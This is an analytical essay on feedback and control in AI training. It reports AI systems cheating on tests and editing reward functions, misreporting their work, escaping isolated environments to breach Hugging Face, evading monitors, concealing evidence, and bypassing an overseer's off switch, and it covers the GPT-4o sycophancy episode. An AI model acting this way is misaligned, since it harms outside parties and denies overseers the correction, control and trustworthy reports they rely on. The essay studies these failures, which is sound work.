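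The experiment's main limitation is that the gold judge was itself a model. It shows what happens when training exploits an imperfect copy of a judge, but models trained to copy people's judgements may differ from those people in other ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. These methods have no separate reward model, so over-optimisation does not come only from having one. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem.

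### Cheating on tests in 2026

Automatic checks can fail in the same way. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

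| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, so an evaluator who missed the cheating would have badly misjudged the model.

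This is close to what Wiener feared, except that he imagined people putting a single purpose into a machine, whereas a language model gets its purpose in at least two ways. Developers reward certain results in training, and users then state what they want in words. The users' words can be right even though the model has learned something else from the rewards. In one training example from OpenAI's technical report on the breach, an agent (a model working on a task with tools such as a web browser) had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it. The copy matched perfectly, so the agent received a reward, and training made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the breach.

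Other cases are harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that it had told to post results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions said to post results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and it posted them there. Two people had given the model conflicting purposes, and it followed the wrong one. That is a failure to rank instructions, and it can be explained without a faulty reward.

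### The off-switch game

People can interrupt a machine only if its off switch works when they need it. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to preserve itself. Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a mathematical problem. A robot can take an action at once, bypassing the person in charge; switch itself off, which has a utility of 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. Researchers call problems of this kind assistance games.

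Suppose the robot thinks that its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Deferring to her is then worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot therefore keeps its off switch, even though it is fairly sure the action is good. It gains 2 on average because the person would stop the action in the one case in ten where it would lose 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

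Now suppose she makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 6.8

This is less than 7, so the robot bypasses her. Most of the loss from her mistakes comes from blocking good actions (1.8), and the rest from allowing bad ones (0.4). The robot would defer to her if she erred less than 2/11 of the time, or about 18 per cent.

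The result also depends on how confident the robot is:

| Robot's probability that the action is bad | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 4.4 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what a person wants has nothing to learn from her, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her. This is a serious objection to relying on uncertainty for safety, because a robot usually becomes more confident as it learns more about what people want. Justified confidence does little harm. But suppose the robot puts the chance that its action is bad at 0.01 when it is really 0.1, and the person misjudges actions 10 per cent of the time. If a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20 and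 no action 0, the robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. With the true probability, acting is worth 7 and deferring 7.9. The robot therefore overrides the person in the situation Wiener described, where a machine is confident in the wrong purpose.

A wrong model of the person causes a similar failure. If she errs 5 per cent of the time but the robot's model assumes 20 per cent, the robot calculates that deferring to her is worth 6.8 when it is worth 8.45. It then bypasses her when it should defer. Bypassing the person is sometimes right, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

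Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called these assumptions typically unrealistic and solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) showed that when the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however, since the robot in the example has 10 per cent doubt and still bypasses the judge who errs 20 per cent of the time.

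Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as doubtful as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. More doubt gives it more reason to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of possible actions. They also pointed out that the robot in their game learns only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and decide for itself.

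Later work has tried to add shutdown as a separate instruction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. The machine should be useful while running and should neither block nor cause its own shutdown. To achieve this, the model requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the machine's other actions.

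These results all concern idealised agents. Developers do not build today's language models to calculate the value of deferring, so the game identifies an incentive but does not predict how any particular model will behave. It also assumes that the robot announces its plan and waits. If a system is already acting, a person has to find out what it is doing before they can decide whether to interrupt it.

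### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway.

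The dates in OpenAI's two accounts show how far the response lagged behind:

| Date | Days from the break-in | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | −46 | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | −14 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a hacking test but advise that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | −6 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
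| 7 July | −4 | Hacking tests resume |
| 11 July | 0 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | +5 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing which model was responsible |
| 19 July | +8 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | +9 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 25 July | +14 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

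Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. METR found that the attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, but could not establish why they ended. OpenAI's alert came a week later, when stopping the tests could still limit further damage, including to OpenAI's own systems, but could no longer prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

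Wiener's bottle manufacturer went bankrupt because information reached him too late. The eight days between the break-in and the alert were the same kind of delay. On 27 June, however, the responders had enough information to trace the activity to a test, and they decided that the test could continue. The team that had noticed similar activity in May also had information that the leaders of the July response lacked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The delay therefore arose partly in detection and partly in the organisation, where people had to recognise what a signal meant and pass it to someone with the authority to act.

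For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At an even rate of 20,000 actions over 48 hours, agents would take about 200 in that time. That is far fewer than they took before anyone at OpenAI intervened in July, but a single action can do lasting harm. The company eventually aims to make shutdown automatic for severe problems. This would remove most of the human delay, but it would share the weakness Wiener saw in failsafe devices, which work only against dangers somebody has thought of.

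OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running on these tests, and OpenAI improved it with hindsight before checking it against the incident, so the check favoured the system. Staff from METR and Redwood Research investigated together but did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the dates on which OpenAI noticed and responded rest on its own account.

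### Pausing as slow feedback

The breach also led OpenAI to pause some training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI resumed each kind of research once it decided it could do so safely. In September, OpenAI cited the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop development when it cannot make a system safe enough.

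This resembles a feedback loop that takes weeks to complete. An incident exposes a gap in a company's safeguards, and the company slows training, repairs the safeguards, tests them and resumes. The loop is far too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it can change the conditions under which the next model learns, much as the slower loop in a learning machine changes the policy and not the current action.

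The first correction was not enough. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It did not announce this until 23 October. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

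Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for an error. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no incident had prompted it, and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In control terms, this is closer to Conant and Ashby's example of a cow that senses the icy wind before its temperature drops.

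The comparison with a thermostat is weakest at the set point, which on a thermostat is a number that anyone can check against the room temperature. Amodei's "higher standard of alignment and security" is not a number, and the company that loses by pausing also decides when the standard has been met. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. When one company pauses, a competitor that continues training benefits every week, so each company has a reason to make its corrections small and short.

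### Evidence against the warning

Many systems do roughly what people intend, even in situations where others cheat. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so the 1,200 that used the message board were a small minority, although many of the rest may never have come across it. Some agents that found it refused to take part, and a few objected to particular steps. OpenAI also ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. When it later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, models' tendency to attack the systems around them could fall by a factor of more than 100. Developers can therefore do a good deal to bring a model's behaviour closer to the intended purpose, even after training has taught it bad habits.

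Developers also catch many failures before release. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. This is encouraging for known faults, but it does not account for hacks that nobody noticed.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but it did so openly enough for people to notice. METR found this partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions.

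The same reasoning makes future improvement hard to interpret. If the next model appears to cheat much less, it may have better aims or it may be better at avoiding detection. METR had some reason to worry about the second possibility, since Sol often reasoned about the tests it was in, and in one incident a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence. METR argued that pre-release tests cannot settle the question, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve its post, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

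The incidents of 2026 also do not show how often such failures happen. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases involving several companies, but gives the total number of runs reviewed for only one. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations, or one for every 47,000 runs. This is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the breaches happened in tests. The total also does not show how many of the runs gave a model any opportunity to reach an outside system. If only 300 did, there would be one breach for every 100 of those runs, which would be alarming.

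The incident counts also depend on who investigates and what companies disclose. Google disclosed in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* made inquiries, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious. To calculate a rate, developers would also have to record the runs in which a model had the same opportunity but didn't act on it.

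## What happens when a model's output shapes the feedback it receives?

Most machine learning theory assumes that examples come from an unchanging source, but a model's answers can change that source once people start using it. A recommendation changes what people watch, and a chatbot's reply changes what its user types next. The developer may then train the next model on what those people watched or typed.

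### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce a theory of "performative" predictions, which affect the outcomes they predict. The bank's prediction helps to fulfil itself, but predictions can also defeat themselves, as when a report of a traffic jam sends drivers to another road.

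Companies usually respond by retraining: they collect new data, fit a new model, release it and repeat. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 2 minutes of watching, and the display adds *b* minutes for every minute predicted:

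watch time = 2 + *b* × prediction

Each retraining sets the new prediction to the watch time that the last prediction produced. If a model instead predicts the delay on a road, and a longer predicted delay keeps drivers away, then *b* is negative.

| Rule for the outcome | First prediction | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video: 2 + 0.5 × prediction | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4.4 | 4 |
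| Video: 2 + 1.5 × prediction | 10 | 17 | 27.5 | 43.3 | 66.9 | None above zero |
| Road: 12 − 0.5 × prediction | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 7.75 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Road: 20 − 1.5 × prediction | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 18.1 | 8 |

In the first row, a prediction of 4 minutes leads people to watch for 4 minutes, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from the stable point by *b*, so the predictions settle if *b* is between −1 and 1 and diverge if *b* is below −1 or above 1. The arithmetic is the same as for the thermostat, with *b* in place of 1 − *k*.

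Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles on a single stable model if the training loss has a suitable shape and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. They also showed that dropping any one of their conditions can prevent it from settling. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least a half and 1 whenever it is lower, so no stable model exists and the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

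A stable model also may not have the smallest error. In another example, adapted from theirs, a user's chance of clicking on an item is 0.6 plus 0.2 times the predicted chance. The stable prediction is 0.75, because it makes the chance exactly 0.75. A prediction of 0.83 makes the chance only 0.77, yet its mean squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because a user who clicks more regularly is easier to predict. A developer who rewards a model for accuracy on the data it generates therefore also rewards it for making people more predictable.

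### When the model's influence is strong

A platform that decides what people see can have a large effect on its own data, so a guarantee that requires a weak effect may not cover it. Hardt proved that a penalty on large predictions can restore stability. With the penalty, each new prediction is the watch time divided by 1 + *d*, where *d* is the strength of the penalty. If *b* is 1.5 and *d* is 1, a prediction of 10 falls to 8.5, then to 7.4, and approaches 4. At that point people watch for 8 minutes, twice the prediction. But the prediction for a video of twice the quality approaches 8, so the platform still ranks the two correctly.

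This ranking is reliable only if every video gains equally from being displayed. When the gains differ, Hardt's formula is quality divided by (1 + *d* − *b*). If *d* = 1, a documentary with quality 3 and *b* = 0.5 settles at 2, while a sensational clip with quality 2 and *b* = 1.5 settles at 4. Retraining is stable here, but the platform ranks the lower-quality clip first.

The same mathematics applies to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If people write a tenth of the text in each round and the latest model writes the rest, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth per round, leaving about 35 per cent of it after ten rounds. If the developer also keeps all the old text, the gap shrinks much more slowly, and the total number of rounds has to grow about a thousandfold each time the gap halves. An earlier proof, described in a survey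 also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), applied only when the amount of model-written text was small.

Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit, and unfiltered model-written text. In practice, developers filter such text, sometimes with unexpected results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and answers with goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher. Models trained with this reward model mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used those models' outputs to fine-tune new ones. If a quirk earns higher scores and the resulting text is used for training, the quirk can grow from one model to the next instead of fading.

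### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

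The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

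An extra reward can change which answer training favours even when the main reward stays the same. In an invented example, the main reward gives a candid answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the candid answer if the ratings carry less than 60 per cent of the total weight, and the flattering answer if they carry more.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none of them named sycophancy as the problem. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the pre-release checks did not include a test for it. The automatic test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of these users' response, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

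The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. If a thermostat's sensor reads 4 degrees too high, a test that uses the same sensor won't reveal the error. The expert testers provided a separate measurement, but it was vague and OpenAI overruled it. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releasing a model and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the trials look good.

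The episode shows that training on approval can produce flattery, but not that the model changed its users, who may have preferred agreeable answers all along. If so, their taste for flattery is a stable signal in Hardt's sense, and repeated retraining would move the model towards it.

### How agreement affects users

Controlled experiments give better evidence of an effect on users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied the effects of sycophantic advice on people in conflict with others. In one analysis, sycophancy raised people's ratings of how right they had been by 1.08 points on the study's scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.53 points. It also raised their rating of the answers by 0.38 points and their intention to use the AI again by 0.51. The effect on feeling right was stronger in people who already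 had a favourable attitude to AI.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises another experiment with a similar result. After talking to an agreeable model, people held more extreme views with more certainty, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also judged the sycophantic answers to be better. Training a model on their ratings would therefore reinforce the behaviour that had distorted their judgment.

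The same paper reports a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases. In 14.7 per cent of all cases, a model abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagreed. Only about a quarter of the sycophantic cases therefore involved a change from a right answer to a wrong one, so the larger figure alone makes the harm to accuracy look worse than it was.

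Agreement can mislead even a user who reasons carefully. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her business plan is sound, and she asks an adviser who judges plans correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the adviser approves, her confidence should rise to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

and to 0.96 if a second, independent adviser of the same quality agrees. But a chatbot that approves of every plan provides no evidence, so her confidence should stay at 60 per cent. If she mistakes its two approvals for independent advice, she becomes 96 per cent sure without having learned anything. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes a way to measure and reduce sycophancy, cites research that found this pattern, with users growing more confident without necessarily getting closer to the truth.

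The user's phrasing also affects how sycophantic a model is. *SWAY* cites experiments in which models were considerably more sycophantic in reply to statements than to questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. It is a conjecture, but a user who has become surer of her plan may be more likely to assert it than to ask about it, which would bring her still more agreement. The experiment on conflicts measured what people said they would do, and an intention to apologise or use a chatbot again is weak evidence about what happens over months of use.

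### Acting repeatedly without retraining

A feedback loop can also change a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Alexander Pan and colleagues described this in 2024 as in-context reward hacking. A model acts, the results are added to the text it reads, and it acts again. Over many rounds, its score on the stated objective rises, but so do side effects that the objective leaves out.

An agent that writes a weekly newsletter might be told to increase the share of readers who open it. Each week it sees how many people opened the email and revises its next subject line. It may find that alarming subject lines work better than accurate ones and make each more alarming than the last. Nobody has trained it to mislead readers, and its first subject line may have been honest, so a test of single answers would miss the problem. The extra rounds have much the same effect as a larger search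 in Gao and colleagues' experiment with reward models.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* studied a more deliberate kind of cheating. Earlier researchers had trained experimental models on a series of tasks that were easy to cheat at, and some of the models went on to edit their own reward function or alter a checklist to appear more successful. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could cheat at such tasks without that training, by reflecting on their previous attempts and trying again. OpenAI had trained both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the result shows that such training can fail over repeated attempts. But these tasks are unusually easy to cheat at, so they are a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary work.

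### Keeping several quantities within bounds

One proposed remedy is to have an agent keep several quantities within limits, as an animal does with its temperature, water and food, instead of maximising one. For example, the newsletter's owner might want between 20 and 30 per cent of readers to open each issue and fewer than 1 per cent to complain.

| Style | Opened | Complaints | Opened minus 5 × complaints | Within both limits? |
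|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 60% | 5% | 35 | No |
| Accurate | 25% | 0.5% | 22.5 | Yes |

An agent that maximises the share of readers who open the newsletter chooses the alarming style. So does one that maximises the combined score in the fourth column, because a large enough gain in readers offsets any number of complaints. An agent that has to stay within both limits chooses the accurate style, and it gains nothing by raising the share who open it above 30 per cent.

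In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models on simple simulated tasks of this kind. The models often kept to the limits at first, but in some runs they later began to increase a single quantity without bound. Telling a language model about the limits is therefore not enough to make it respect them throughout a long task.

Even an agent that respects its limits may have the wrong ones. Misled readers may never complain, and an agent could keep complaints below 1 per cent by making the complaint form hard to find, much as a candle under a thermostat's sensor keeps the heating off while the room gets cold. A badly chosen limit usually does less harm than a badly chosen quantity to maximise, because the agent has no reason to push further once it is inside the limit. But this advantage disappears if the agent cannot reach the limits, or if it looks ahead and takes drastic precautions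 against ever leaving them.

### The rater inside the loop

Diagrams of reinforcement learning from human feedback usually place the human rater outside the system, like a sensor that measures how good each answer is. Second-order cybernetics, which von Foerster and others developed, places the observer inside the system. Zhang (2023) explains in *Cybernetic Environment* that researchers studying how self-regulating systems build models of their surroundings came to realise that they were themselves building models of those systems.

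Zhang illustrates the idea with a 1959 study of frogs. The frog's eye processes the image through four groups of nerve fibres and sends the brain information about moving objects rather than a copy of the scene, so the frog hunts anything small that moves like a fly. On this view, an observer's report depends on how the observer is built as well as on what is there.

Chatbots partly shape the standards of a rater who uses them every day. Suppose she gives top marks to answers that are one point friendlier than she is used to, so training keeps the model one point above her standard. Suppose too that her standard moves a fifth of the way towards the model's behaviour each month. Both then rise by 0.2 points a month. After ten months the model is 2 points friendlier, but her ratings have not changed, because the model is still one point above her standard.

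To detect this drift, a developer needs a reference that the model has not influenced. The developer could mix last year's answers into this year's comparisons, recruit raters who seldom use chatbots, or check claims against facts that do not depend on anyone's taste. Second-order cybernetics explains why such references are needed but gives no method for finding them. A developer can find out whether a rater's standards have moved since last year without settling the theory's stronger claims, which make the problem look hopeless. Zhang describes one such view, on which people have no direct access to an outside reality and know only the one that their minds construct.

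### What control theory can guarantee

Engineers have begun to apply control theory directly to language models. Nosrati and colleagues review methods that steer a model through its prompt, its weights or its internal activity. They also review methods that treat the model as a dynamic system whose internal state changes as it reads. Engineers can then ask whether some input would bring the model to a desired state (controllability), whether they can infer its state from its outputs (observability), and whether its state stays within limits (stability).

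A proof of stability can show that a system's state stays within limits. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and at each step the new state is 0.9 times the old one plus an input between −1 and 1. No sequence of inputs can take the state beyond 10 in either direction. Nosrati and colleagues hope that this kind of analysis will ensure "bounded, reliable outputs". It can establish the bound but not the reliability, since a model can give a false answer while every number inside it stays within limits. Controllability can also be a risk, because if every state of a model can be reached with some prompt, an attacker may find those prompts, just as the developer may.

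Rodemann and Bailie offer a different guarantee, for algorithms that choose their own training data. In self-training, for example, a model learns from labelled examples, labels some new ones itself, adds those it is most confident about to the training set, and learns again. They show that the resulting error is limited by the sum of two distances: how far the original random sample may be from the population, and how far the algorithm has since moved the sample. A developer can stop the algorithm before the total gets too large. The guarantee holds even if the model's own labels are wrong, but it assumes that the population stays the same, so it does not cover a chatbot that changes its users.

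For that case, engineers have to analyse the model and the user together. Suppose a user's next level of certainty is the average of her present level and the level in the chatbot's reply. If the replies stay at a fixed level, she settles at that level. Suppose also that the chatbot always replies with 1.2 times the certainty she has just expressed. Given a steady input, it gives a steady output. Each is stable when tested alone, but together they give

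next certainty = 0.5 × certainty + 0.5 × 1.2 × certainty = 1.1 × certainty

Her certainty grows by 10 per cent with every exchange and has more than doubled after eight. If the chatbot replied with 0.8 times her certainty, her certainty would shrink by 10 per cent each time. To find out whether a real chatbot makes its users more or less certain, a developer would have to measure how strongly they respond to it. That response differs from person to person, and it may change as people get used to the model.
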